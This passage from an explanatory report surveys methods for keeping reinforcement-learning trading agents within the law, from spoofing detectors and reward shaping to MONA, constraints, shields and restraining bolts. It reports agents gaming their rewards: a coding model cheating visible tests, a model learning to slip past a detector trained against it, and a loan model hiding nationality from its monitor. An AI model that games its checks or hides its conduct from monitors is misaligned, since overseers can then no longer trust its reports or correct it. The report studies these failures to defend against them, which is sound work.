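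A simulated regulator shortens the delay. The designer adds a program to the training market that investigates trades and imposes fines, so that four years of legal proceedings can pass in minutes. The agent can then receive hundreds of fines and learn what tends to trigger them. But it learns to satisfy this particular regulator, and if the program recognises only one style of spoofing, the agent has an incentive to find another. A police agent played a similar role in Riveret and colleagues' simulation, but its job was much easier than a market regulator's because it could see negligence directly and never had to infer the purpose of an order.

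Return redistribution is a more technical remedy. It leaves the fine where it is but gives each earlier step its share of the blame. A second model reads a trading history one step at a time and predicts the final total, including any fine. The agent's reward for each step becomes the change in that prediction:

new reward = predicted total after the step − predicted total before it

If the prediction falls from $50,000 to −$150,000 when the agent places its false bids, the agent immediately receives a $200,000 penalty. The starting prediction plus all the later changes equals the predicted final total, so the method moves the reward around without creating any. The predictor is hard to train because it needs many complete histories, some with fines and some without. A simulator can generate them if it includes a regulator. A predictor trained on real cases would learn what gets traders caught,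 which may differ from what is illegal.

### A price or a sanction?

If any of these remedies works, the agent learns the expected penalty for breaking the law and weighs it against the gain. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguishes a price, which someone pays to do something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. The agent's calculation treats the two as the same. A parking fee and a parking fine might both be $50, but only the fee buys the right to park.

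According to the Living Economics website's summary of Cooter's argument, most people will obey a reasonable legal standard backed by a reasonable sanction. Some people instead treat the sanction as a price, reduced by the chance that they won't get caught. An RL agent that maximises expected return always does this, because a fine counts only as a subtraction from that return.

Suppose a firm charges its agent $70,000 for each day of spoofing. That would deter the agent that bids for 2,500 shares, whose gain is $61,359. But when Byrd set the bids at 1,500 shares, the agent made $120,997 a day, so it could keep spoofing, pay the charge and still have about $51,000 a day left.

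Becker might not object, because he asks how many offences a society should permit and weighs the harm they do against what the offenders gain. On that view, the charge should reflect the harm. The fast traders in Byrd's market lost about $7 million a day, and a charge of that size would deter both versions of the agent. But spoofing is illegal even for a trader who can pay for the damage.

A designer can try to turn the price back into a prohibition by making the charge much larger than any likely profit. Living Economics describes a sanction as a sudden jump in costs at the edge of what the law forbids, and a charge of $1 million a day would produce one. But Byrd's restricted agent made only $405 a day without spoofing, so if the system wrongly charged it on more than about one day in 2,500, it would do better not to trade at all. The agent would also still break the law whenever that paid,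 and at a gain of $61,359 a day, any form of spoofing that the system caught less than about 6% of the time would be worth the risk.

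## Can a learned detector of misconduct keep the agent within the rules?

A firm that wants to penalise an agent for spoofing, or placing false bids, on the day it happens needs a program that can recognise the false bids that day. Nobody has defined spoofing precisely enough to write such a program by hand, but a simulator can produce any number of examples. Byrd trained a detector on such examples, then used its score to steer the trading agent away from spoofing.

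### Learning to recognise a spoofer

Byrd's simulator recorded every order and cancellation, including those of the hand-written spoofing program. Byrd cut each trader's day into sequences of 20 consecutive actions, about 2.6 million in all. Of these, 84,666 (3.2%) came from the spoofing program and became the examples of spoofing. Byrd labelled every sequence from the program as spoofing, whatever orders it contained, unless the program was in an honest mode that left out the false bids.

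A neural network then learned to give each sequence a score between 0 and 1, written Θ (theta). The data described each action by its type (order or cancellation), direction (buy or sell), price and size. Byrd tried different combinations of these and found that type and direction were enough. On the fifth of the data held out from training, the final network missed one of about 16,900 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 others.

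That result is surprising because the detector never receives the price or size of an order. It cannot distinguish a bid for one share from a bid for 2,500 shares, although a bid for one share would hardly mislead anybody. In an earlier test, a network that received only the type of each action, not its direction, missed just 18 spoofing sequences. The detector may therefore have learned one particular program's pattern of placing and cancelling orders. It did generalise to other spoofers to some extent, giving high average scores to Byrd's second spoofing rule and to the unconstrained learning agent.

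### Two ways to use the score

Reward shaping reduces the agent's profit whenever it closes a position at a gain:

new reward = profit × (1 − Θ)

Here Θ is the score for the agent's last 20 orders and cancellations. Losses still count in full. The agent's state does not record those 20 actions, so the same sale in the same state may earn the full profit one time and almost nothing another, and the agent can learn only the average reward.

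The other method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. An unguided agent picks its actions at random, with odds in proportion to e^Q, where Q is the action's entry in the table. Before each choice, the reranking method adds each possible action to the agent's last 19 and asks the detector to score the result. If Θₐ is the score with action a added, then

chance of a = e^(Q(s, a) × (1 − Θₐ)) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all actions

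If an agent can either bid (Q of 3) or do nothing (Q of 1), it bids 88% of the time without guidance. If the detector scores the bid 0.9 and doing nothing 0, the bid's exponent falls from 3 to 0.3 and the agent bids 33% of the time.

Reranking does not completely rule out an action. Even at a score of 1, the agent in this example would still bid 27% of the time, because the bid's Q would fall to 0 and e⁰ is 1. As printed, the formula also raises negative values. If the bid's Q were −2, a score of 0.9 would raise it to −0.2 and make the agent more likely to bid.

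### Did the guided agents stop spoofing?

Byrd trained one agent with each method and compared them with the earlier traders. The dollar figures are daily averages:

| | Detector score | Trader's own profit | Each of nine order-book traders | Each zero-intelligence trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 | +$55 |
| Agent with reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 | +$1,263 |
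| Agent with shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 | +$1,268 |
| Spoofing rule | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 | +$2,261 |
| Unguided agent | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 | +$10,510 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned respectable profits "without learning to spoof". Their detector scores fell by at least 90%, and they did far less damage than the unguided agent. But the same detector guided their training, which rewarded low scores. The low scores therefore show that the agents learned to score low, and are much weaker evidence that they didn't learn to spoof, especially since the detector learned from one hand-written program.

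The other columns give reason for doubt, because in them the guided agents look like spoofers. They earned about forty times as much as the honest rule, and the order-book traders lost about fifty times more to them than to the honest rule. Those losses, and the gains to the zero-intelligence traders, were a little over half as large as under the known spoofing rule.

Occasional lapses can't easily explain this. If the shaped agent's score of 0.072 came from short bursts of the unguided agent's behaviour, those bursts would make up roughly a tenth of its trading and earn about $5,900 a day. Another $14,000 or so a day, 27 times what the honest rule earns, would have to come from conduct that the detector doesn't flag.

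The agents may have found a form of manipulation the detector had never seen, or they may have made legitimate use of a wider set of actions. Neither of the honest traders in Byrd's experiments ever leaves a bid waiting in the book. The restricted agent can't, and the honest rule buys only at the price immediately available, so nobody knows what a patient, sincere bidder would earn in this market. The order-book traders respond to any imbalance between bids and offers, so a large sincere bid might also lead them to overpay. The guided agents also avoided the disastrous losses that the unguided agent suffered, probably because its bids were filled.

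A fairly simple experiment could separate the two readings. The trained agent would trade through the same market days twice, with the same random numbers, but in the second run the order-book traders couldn't see its waiting bids. The bids would stay in the exchange, so anyone could still trade with them. The agent's profit should stay near $20,000 if it doesn't depend on what the bids lead those traders to believe, and fall towards $500 if it does.

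*TradeGauntlet* runs each simulated trading strategy twice on the same market path, once with prices that respond to the visible orders and once with prices that don't, and treats the difference in final wealth as the gain from moving the price. It warns that this difference is not a legal measure. A sincere bid can also move the price, so if profit drops when prices stop responding, a second test would have to check the trader's purpose, for example by making every bid certain to trade. Byrd did not run either test.

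### How high does the score have to be?

Under reward shaping, spoofing still pays if the profit that remains after the reduction is larger than the profit from honest trading. If the best honest alternative is the restricted agent's $405 a day, a $61,764 spoof remains the better choice when

$61,764 × (1 − Θ) > $405

This holds for any score below about 0.993. The unguided agent's average score of 0.755 would leave it with about $15,100, or 37 times the honest profit.

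On those figures, shaping should have failed. The score probably fell anyway because the agent had a better alternative than $405. The shaped agent earned $19,987 at a score of 0.072, which leaves about $18,500, more than the $15,100 from open spoofing. (This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages and ignores that losses count in full.) Shaping therefore rewards whatever makes the most money without a high score, whether that is honest trading or manipulation that the detector misses.

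Multiplying the profit by 1 − Θ also means that a caught spoof can never be worth less than nothing, apart from fees. A subtracted penalty can be larger than the gain. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested penalties of different sizes on a language model that learned to write programs. The model could cheat, for instance by printing the expected answers to the visible tests without solving the problem, and its prompt encouraged this. The reward was

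reward = (1 if the program passes the visible tests, otherwise 0) − λ × detector score

With λ at 0.5, a cheat that passes and gets a detector score of 1 still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0. With λ at 1, both earn 0, so a passing cheat that the detector scores below 1 earns more than an honest failure. With λ at 2, a passing cheat with a detector score of 1 earns −1.

The results closely matched that arithmetic. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the passing programs were cheats. In the runs with the HackTrace detector, the share was 81% at a λ of 0.5, 30% at 1, and between 1% and 5% at 2 or 10. Under the strong penalties, honest passes also rose from at most 8% of attempts to more than 27%, so the model had not simply stopped trying.

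Byrd's formula can be rewritten as profit − Θ × profit, which corresponds to a λ of 1. After longer training at that weight, cheating fell to zero with the HackTrace detector but was still 51% with another detector.

### Training against the detector

Jiang and colleagues also avoided the circularity in Byrd's evaluation by having a separate language model judge whether the passing programs were cheats. The separate judge mattered in one run, where the penalty came from a simple detector based on the words in the code. At first, this detector scored a cheat above an honest program 96% of the time. After 240 training steps, it did so only 14% of the time, and nearly every cheat scored low. Cheats made up 46% of the passing programs in training.

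Anyone who looked only at that detector's scores would have concluded that the model had almost stopped cheating. A second detector, which had played no part in the training, still caught 96% of the cheats. The obvious precaution for a trading firm is to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for checking. (Evasion isn't inevitable. Another simple detector, which used the structure of the code as well as its text, still worked after the same 240 steps.)

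Spoofing detectors have the same weakness. *Market Manipulation* (Wang and Wellman, 2020) set up a contest between a simulated regulator and a simulated manipulator. The regulator trained a detector to tell a spoofer's orders from those of a market maker, a dealer who offers both to buy and to sell. A second network then rewrote the spoofer's orders to resemble the market maker's while changing them as little as possible. The regulator retrained its detector on the disguised orders, and the contest continued for three rounds.

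| | Payoff | Share of original price effect | Caught by existing detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofer | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | 50% | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same trading plan, no false orders | 324 | 0% | – | – |

Each new disguise got past the existing detector almost every time, but the retrained detector then caught every case. The disguises also made the spoofing less effective, and by the second round the spoofer earned no more than a trader who followed the same buying and selling plan without placing false orders. *The Agentic Regulator* summarises this work as a model that learned to spoof and to hide it, which leaves out this loss of effect and that Wang and Wellman supplied the spoofing strategy themselves.

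This is good news for regulators if it holds more widely. But the disguising network was trained only to fool the detector and stay close to the original orders, not to make money. Wang and Wellman say it is not yet known whether a cleverer disguise could keep more of the effect.

*TradeGauntlet* (November 2026) provides some evidence that a learned detector can keep the agent within the rules. It describes a program that searched for the order schedules that gained most from moving the price, with a heavy penalty for any alert from a set of fixed surveillance rules. In one simulated market, the best schedule kept about 81% of the gain from an openly manipulative strategy and set off no alerts in 100 trials. When schedules from the calm simulated market were tested on real Nasdaq price movements, they set off alerts in more than half of the periods. When the search started again on the real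 price paths, alerts fell to about one period in ten, but in one of the three settings the schedules lost about 70% of their gain.

A separate learned detector caught the hidden schedules in all 2,400 test sessions. It had been trained on random schedules of the same general kind, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. If one in every 100 sessions by such dealers were manipulative, that error rate would produce about 15 false alarms for each real case. If the detector's flags were used as a training penalty, the same errors would teach an honest dealer to trade less.

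Retraining also needs new labels. In a simulator, the researchers know which orders are manipulative because they put them there, but a firm whose agent has found a new kind of spoof has no list of the manipulative orders.

### A reputation that takes time to repair

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a reputation, a number w between 0 and 1 that carries past misconduct forward, whereas a score for one run of orders affects only one sale. The method multiplies every positive reward by w and every negative reward by 2 − w, so an agent with a reputation of 0 receives no positive reward and twice the negative reward.

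The reputation depends on two sets of norms. One contains written rules, such as speed limits, which the agent can't break because the system replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The other contains unwritten norms, which a model learns from records of how people behave. After each action, the system updates the reputation:

new w = the smaller of δ and [w + α × (e^w − 1) + 0.001]

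Here δ measures how well the latest action fitted the norms, using whichever set it fitted worse. A bad action therefore lowers the reputation at once, while good actions restore it gradually, at a rate set by α.

Varys and colleagues used a small grid world to calculate how the speed of reputation recovery affects an agent's best choice. The agent can reach its goal by the polite route, which goes round a lawn, or by cutting across the lawn, which breaks an unwritten norm. When a lost reputation takes four good steps to recover, the worst shortcut is worth 86 and the polite route 67. At five steps, that shortcut is worth only 15, but a milder trespass is still worth 75. The polite route becomes the best choice only when recovery takes nine steps; with faster recovery, the agent gains more by trespassing and losing its reputation.

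The researchers also trained agents to drive across a simulated road junction. With only the written rules, the agent accelerated aggressively and finished in about 150 time steps, while the simulated "human" drivers it was supposed to resemble took 217 to 225. With only the learned norms, it drove through without giving way. With both, and a slow recovery, it took about 225 steps and drove much like the simulated drivers.

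That study did not involve trading, and spoofing would be a harder case. The written half of the system lists the actions allowed in each state, and every action in a spoof is allowed. The system would therefore have to rely almost entirely on its learned half to prevent spoofing, and what that half learns depends on whose records it is trained on. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can adopt any conduct in the data that complies with the written rules. If the records included traders whose spoofing was never caught, the system would treat spoofing as normal.

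The reputation itself could still be useful for a trading agent. It summarises past conduct in the agent's state with a single number, whereas a full record of recent actions would need millions of states. But the reputation would have to take longer to recover than a spoofer is willing to wait between rounds.

### Taking away the reason to plan a scheme

All of these methods need something that recognises misconduct. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent some schemes that nobody can recognise. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent trains to maximise only

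immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is a person's or another model's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent's own future rewards don't count, which is the same as setting the discount factor to zero.

In the example trade at the start of the report, ordinary Q-learning passes the $49 from the sale back until the $1 purchase has a value of $38.69. Under MONA, the purchase stays at −$1, so the agent will buy only if the overseer's approval is worth more than $1. A false bid also costs a small charge now and pays off at a later sale, but MONA doesn't credit the bid with that payoff. The agent bids when the overseer thinks a bid is sensible, and it gains nothing in training from secretly bidding up the price.

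An overseer who can't tell an honest bid from a false one may still approve some bids that happen to mislead other traders. MONA removes the incentive to combine such bids into a scheme, but a scheme could still occur because the model may already have learned one elsewhere.

One of the three experiments by Farquhar and colleagues resembles a legal problem. A language model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then approve or reject the loan using only its rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

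With ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for another. The monitor almost never detected this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and its score was close to the best possible without using nationality.

The experiment is better evidence that a monitor can miss a profitable scheme than that monitoring teaches a model to hide one. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal. Farquhar and colleagues do warn that monitoring could teach an agent to hide misconduct. If an agent training to make a profit stumbles on a criminal way to earn money and a scanner penalises it, further training may teach the agent to get past the scanner.

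MONA has a serious drawback for a trading firm, because the overseer has to judge a bid before anyone knows whether it made money. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the result, the hidden signals came back. The firm must therefore give up realised profit as a guide to anything beyond the next step. It then loses the strategies that no overseer would have predicted, which are a large part of the reason to use RL. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for much more capable systems, but in January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then.

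The method also does nothing about misconduct that fits into a single step. If an agent chooses a trading program once a minute and lets it run, a program as fast as Coscia's can complete a spoof within one step, so the profit counts as an immediate reward.

A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026), tested MONA with a learned model as the overseer, which a fast market would probably require. It used another of the original test settings, a small grid in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original results, ordinary RL led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, and MONA with a perfect overseer led to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With the best learned overseer, Heath saw no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

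That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

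## Can constraints and formal logic keep the agent lawful?

An agent can still break the law when the profit exceeds the penalty, and a learned detector can miss the offence. Engineers can instead cap the number of violations separately from the reward, or write the law in a formal language and check each action against it.

### A limit on violations

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a second number after each action, called the cost. Suppose the cost is 1 when the action breaks the law and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to

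maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] while keeping E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

Here E means the expected value, r is the profit, c measures violations and d is a limit the designer sets. Profit and violations stay in separate sums, so a large profit cannot make up for going over the limit.

Most RL methods can maximise only one number, so the training algorithm usually combines the two with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

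new reward = profit − λ × cost

The algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ during training, whereas the designer chooses the weight of an ordinary penalty. It raises λ while the agent is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the agent is under. The designer therefore sets the number of violations allowed and the algorithm finds the penalty needed to enforce it, instead of the designer fixing the penalty and leaving the number of violations to the agent.

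Byrd's unconstrained agent made $61,764 a day, and the agent that could not spoof made $405. Suppose those are the only two ways to trade, and the firm allows spoofing on 5% of days on average. The best policy then spoofs on exactly 5% of days and earns

0.05 × $61,764 + 0.95 × $405 ≈ $3,473 a day

Spoofing any less would give up profit that the limit allows. The right value of λ is $61,359, the gain from one day of spoofing. The agent would spoof every day if λ were lower and never if it were higher, so λ tends to swing above and below that figure during training. To hit 5%, the agent has to decide at random each morning, with a 5% chance of spoofing.

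A limit on expected violations therefore allows some violations, in this case about 13 days of spoofing a year. That suits a law that sets a quantity, such as a cap on a factory's emissions, but the law bans all spoofing.

The designer can set the limit to zero, and on these figures the agent would go back to earning $405. But assigning the cost still requires a detector that recognises spoofing. If the detector occasionally flags honest trades, every way of trading has an expected cost above zero, and the only policy within the limit is not to trade. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes the same problem in a self-driving car whose top priority is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage.

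### Blocking an action before it happens

A shield blocks individual unlawful actions as the agent proposes them, instead of working on averages. Designers build the shield in advance from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment (Neufeld, 2024, *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*).

Temporal logic adds words about time, such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", to the usual "and", "or" and "not". A crude rule against spoofing might define a violation as

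eventually (the agent sells while it has a bid open, and nobody fills the bid until the agent cancels it)

Software can turn such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the forbidden pattern has happened so far. This one needs to record only whether the agent has sold with a bid still open. Adding it would give Byrd's agent the memory it needs for this rule and only double the number of states.

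The shield needs the model because the last step is often too late to intervene. A shield that waits until the agent tries to cancel its bids must either allow the violation or leave the agent stuck with them. In Neufeld's example, a car that enters a one-way street leading to a private road can then only trespass or reverse illegally. A shield with a map could have blocked the turn into the street.

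The model can be quite small for a rule about the agent's own orders, but for the rule against causing a disorderly market, it would have to predict how every other trader reacts. Any guarantee also applies only to the model, so a shield that works perfectly there can still fail in a market that behaves differently.

Finance researchers have borrowed the general idea. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) describes a design for agents in simulated reinsurance in which regulation determines which decisions are allowed and the reward settles trade-offs among them.

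### Rules with exceptions

Laws are rarely as self-contained as that formula. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a set of driving rules along these lines:

- A driver must not proceed at a red light.
- Turning right counts as proceeding.
- A driver may turn right at a red light if it is safe.
- Moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

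The first two rules forbid a right turn at a red light. The permission overrides that ban unless another object is too close. A program that treated each rule as a separate, absolute limit would never turn right on red.

Defeasible deontic logic can handle this. "Deontic" means it deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" means a conclusion stands only until a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. The "counts as" rules connect legal terms to things the agent can detect. For example, a hospital's system might record that somebody opened a file, but a further rule must establish that opening it counts as violating a patient's privacy.

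A group based mainly at the Vienna University of Technology has spent several years combining this logic with RL. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added a supervisor that uses a theorem prover to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). Before every move, the supervisor translates the situation into logic, works out which moves the rules forbid and passes the rest to the agent. If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor picks the least bad one.

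Pac-Man normally earns 200 points for eating a "scared" ghost, but the researchers made this illegal. Without the supervisor, the agent ate about 1.7 ghosts a game and scored 1,504 on average. With it, the agent ate none in 100 games and scored 1,212.

In a variant that protected only the blue ghost, the supervisor still let through about one violation in 100 games. The researchers found two causes in its log. Sometimes the ghosts cornered Pac-Man and left no lawful move. At other times Pac-Man reached a ghost at the same moment as the pellet that makes ghosts scared, so the rule did not yet apply when the supervisor checked. The researchers added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from four risky spots, and the violations stopped. A firm's compliance staff could likewise learn from such a log, but not from a table of Q-values.

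### Teaching the agent to plan around the law

The supervisor only filters moves, so the agent keeps planning without taking the rules into account. It will drive up to the private road, find the way blocked and turn back.

In a 2022 paper, Neufeld therefore brought the supervisor into training, a method called norm-guided RL. The agent keeps two tables, one for expected reward and one for expected violations. It finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one among them with the highest expected reward. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as compliant. Doubling the penalty, for example, doubles every entry in the violations table, so the ranking stays the same.

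This removes the price of an offence. An agent that puts violations first would turn down $61,764 as readily as $1.

The 2022 test used a tiny maze with one ghost, 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games:

| | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| Norm-guided training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
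| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Filtering alone achieved perfect compliance but ruined the agent's play. Norm-guided training kept the score up but did not prevent a sixth of the violations. Combining the two did best on almost every measure, and the one remaining violation was the pellet accident again. The combination also outscored the agent with no rules, which is odd because that agent was free to play the same way. Training had probably not found the best policy for the agent with no rules, so the table may understate how much obeying the rules lowers the score.

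### What to do after breaking a rule

Some obligations arise only after someone breaks another. For example, a company that breaks a contract must pay compensation. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and any method that simply sorts actions into lawful and unlawful has difficulty handling them.

The Vienna group tests them with a travelling merchant, an RL agent that gathers wood and ore on a map and sells them at a market. The merchant must not enter dangerous areas. If it enters one and bandits attack, it must give up its goods instead of fighting. The merchant cannot avoid one dangerous area on the map, but it can choose whether to take a profitable route through another.

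In the 2024 paper, Neufeld showed that norm-guided RL gets this wrong. Inside the dangerous area, the merchant is breaking a rule whatever it does, so fighting and surrendering receive the same penalty. The merchant therefore fights, because fighting is more profitable. A trading agent with this flaw would have no reason to limit the damage once it had broken the law.

Neufeld's remedy was to count violations. Fighting breaks two rules and surrendering breaks one, so the merchant now gave up its goods and then avoided the second area. Neufeld also worked out the results of the checks before training, which took about half a second and cut training time by more than 99%. However, the number of cases doubles with every yes-or-no fact the rules mention, so 20 such facts give more than a million cases.

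An agent that counts violations will also commit one now to avoid two later, which a lawyer might not accept. On a different map, the merchant voluntarily entered a dangerous area because staying out would have forced it through two others later. The law sometimes excuses a smaller wrong that prevents a larger one, but a trader could hardly defend a spoof on the ground that it avoided two later ones. Discounting can also reverse this choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps away together weigh 0.70 as much as one now, so the agent would choose the two.

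### Restraining bolts

The supervisor's logic cannot express deadlines or sequences, so it cannot represent spoofing. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, a 2024 paper by the same group (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan), uses a method that can. A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, is a set of temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward or penalty attached. The agent's state includes the position of each formula's automaton, so the agent can learn which of its earlier steps led towards a penalty.

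Earlier methods rewarded the agent for complying, which backfired. An agent complies with a ban on cutting trees whenever it isn't cutting one, so it can collect the reward by wasting time. Neufeld and colleagues calculated that no reward would work in a small example with a merchant, because it had to exceed 103 for the merchant to leave the trees alone but stay below 60 to keep the merchant from lingering in a dangerous area to collect it.

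Their version penalises violations instead. It handled three kinds of rule on the merchant's map:

| Rule | Penalty | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid danger, and surrender if attacked there | 5 for entering, 120 for not surrendering | Surrendered in the unavoidable area and skipped the other |
| Do not cut wood, except when carrying none | 100, cancelled by the exception | Cut wood exactly once |
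| Reach the market before sunset | 50 | Took a shorter, less profitable route |

The researchers found these penalties by trial and error, and they work because the merchant's possible gains are small. The bolt again lets a large enough reward outweigh the penalty for a violation, which norm-guided RL had prevented. A penalty of 50 would not deter an agent that makes an extra $61,359 by spoofing.

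A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), replaced the guesswork with an algorithm. (MORL is multi-objective RL.) The designer ranks the rules, and the algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. They proved that the best policy under those penalties first minimises discounted violations of the top rule, then of the next, and so on.

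The ranking can settle conflicts. When the only rule was to avoid danger, the merchant circled its home until time ran out, much like the car in the garage. When the researchers ranked reaching the market by sunset above that rule, the merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and stayed out of the other. Each rule has its own table, so a designer can suspend a rule or bring it back without training the agent from scratch, which would help when the law changes.

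But computing the penalties for those two rules took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even though the map was far simpler than a stock market.

### What happens with neural networks

In July 2026, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler applied restraining bolts to neural networks playing Pac-Man in a larger maze. The game had too many states for the exact algorithm, so they tried 100 sets of penalties for each set of rules and kept the one with the best score, which combined points and violations.

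With no rules, the agents ate between 3.6 and 3.7 ghosts a game. With a ban on eating ghosts, the better of two standard training methods brought this down to 0.0048, or about one ghost in 208 games. The average score fell from about 1,500 to 840.

The agents also had to follow two conflicting rules. The first, which took priority, was to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and the second was never to eat a ghost. The best compromise is to eat exactly one. With one training method, the agents broke the priority rule in 3.6% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts on average, close to the ideal. With the other, they broke it in 41% of games and won only 18%. A third rule, a contrary-to-duty obligation, required the agent to give up a turn after eating a ghost, and the better agents almost always obeyed it.

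These results are good, but they come without the guarantee. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately gave up strict priorities because of the parked car, and their scoring lets a large improvement on a minor rule outweigh a slight worsening on a major one. In one set of tests, insisting more strongly on the major rule barely reduced its violations and caused many more violations of the minor one. Trading rules off in this way is sensible for a car, but it also means that somebody has decided how many violations of the major rule are acceptable, as with the 5% limit on spoofing.

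All the Vienna experiments also depend on labels. The game's data show whether a ghost is scared and whether Pac-Man has eaten it, and the logic starts from those facts. An exchange's data show orders and cancellations, but not which bids are false.

### Traffic law

Researchers have encoded more traffic law than any other kind, because most traffic rules depend on quantities a car can measure rather than on the driver's intent.

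The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) draws on temporal-logic versions of the rules for interstates and intersections, and on work on formalising exceptions. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites a version of the rules for ships. Signal temporal logic deals with continuous quantities, so it can express how far a car is over the speed limit as well as whether it is over.

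Even with formal logic, somebody has to turn standards into numbers. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) trained an agent to drive on a simulated highway while following specified driving behaviours. One formula classes a car ahead as dangerously close when its distance is below 0.1 in both directions, in the simulator's units. The formulas feed a reward machine, an automaton that rewards or penalises the agent as it moves from one stage to the next. The designers adjust these rewards and penalties to control which behaviour takes priority.

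Newer work applies encoded rules to large driving models. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (November 2026) starts with a model that has learned by copying expert drivers. In each situation, the model proposes a group of actions. A program scores each action by its average compliance with the rules that apply at that moment, adds a small bonus for the share of rules the action satisfies, and subtracts a penalty for departing from what the expert did. Training then shifts the model towards the actions that score better than the rest of the group.

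This method is practical because nobody has to predict everything on the road or prove anything in advance. But it is soft, because training still favours the best proposed action even when every one breaks a rule. Averaging also gives every rule equal weight, so if ten rules apply, breaking one lowers the score by about a tenth, whether it concerns a red light or a turn signal. The penalty for departing from expert driving should stop the car from staying still to avoid breaking the law, but it will also preserve the experts' bad habits.

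### When the simulator is wrong

Soft penalties can fail even when a program can calculate every violation exactly. Zhang (2025), in *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that trade on volatility, the expected size of price movements. The "laws" in this study are pricing axioms, mathematical conditions that option prices must meet to rule out riskless profit, rather than statutes that a regulator enforces.

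Zhang generated data that obeyed the axioms perfectly and trained a neural network to imitate it. Slight errors in the imitation created riskless profits that did not exist in the original. Zhang calls these "ghost arbitrage" and proves that, under certain assumptions, ordinary RL gives an agent an incentive to pursue them. None of the agents trained in the imitation with a penalty for breaking the axioms made money on average, whereas a strategy that never traded made 0.0191 per step. The agents also coped much worse with sudden shocks than simple fixed strategies did.

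It is strange that a strategy with no position makes any money, so that comparison may reflect how the study measures profit more than how the agents perform. Agents that don't make money are also a poor test of whether a penalty can restrain profitable lawbreaking. The point about simulators is more useful, because Byrd's agent, a shield and a restraining bolt can all rely on a model of the market, and an agent that searches hard for profit will find the places where the model is wrong. Zhang recommends building the axioms into the set of allowed strategies instead of adding a penalty.

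### Which laws these methods reach

Ashton's six kinds of law show where formal methods run out.

| Kind of law | Can these methods enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Restricted state | Yes, if the agent can measure the state |
| Restricted state that the agent caused | Only with a model of what would have happened without the agent |
| Action sequence | Yes for a precise rule, but not for a standard such as "careless" |
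| Action sequence leading to a state | Partly: temporal logic can express that a death followed the conduct, but not that the conduct caused it |
| Inchoate offence | Partly: a shield can block actions that are likely to lead to harm |
| Intent rule | No |

The methods in this section can't account for intent, because they all need a label for each action or state, and no label shows what a bid is for. Ward and colleagues test for intent by checking whether another policy would do as well if the outcome were guaranteed. Their test applies to a whole policy, so a shield can't use it to decide whether to block the next order.

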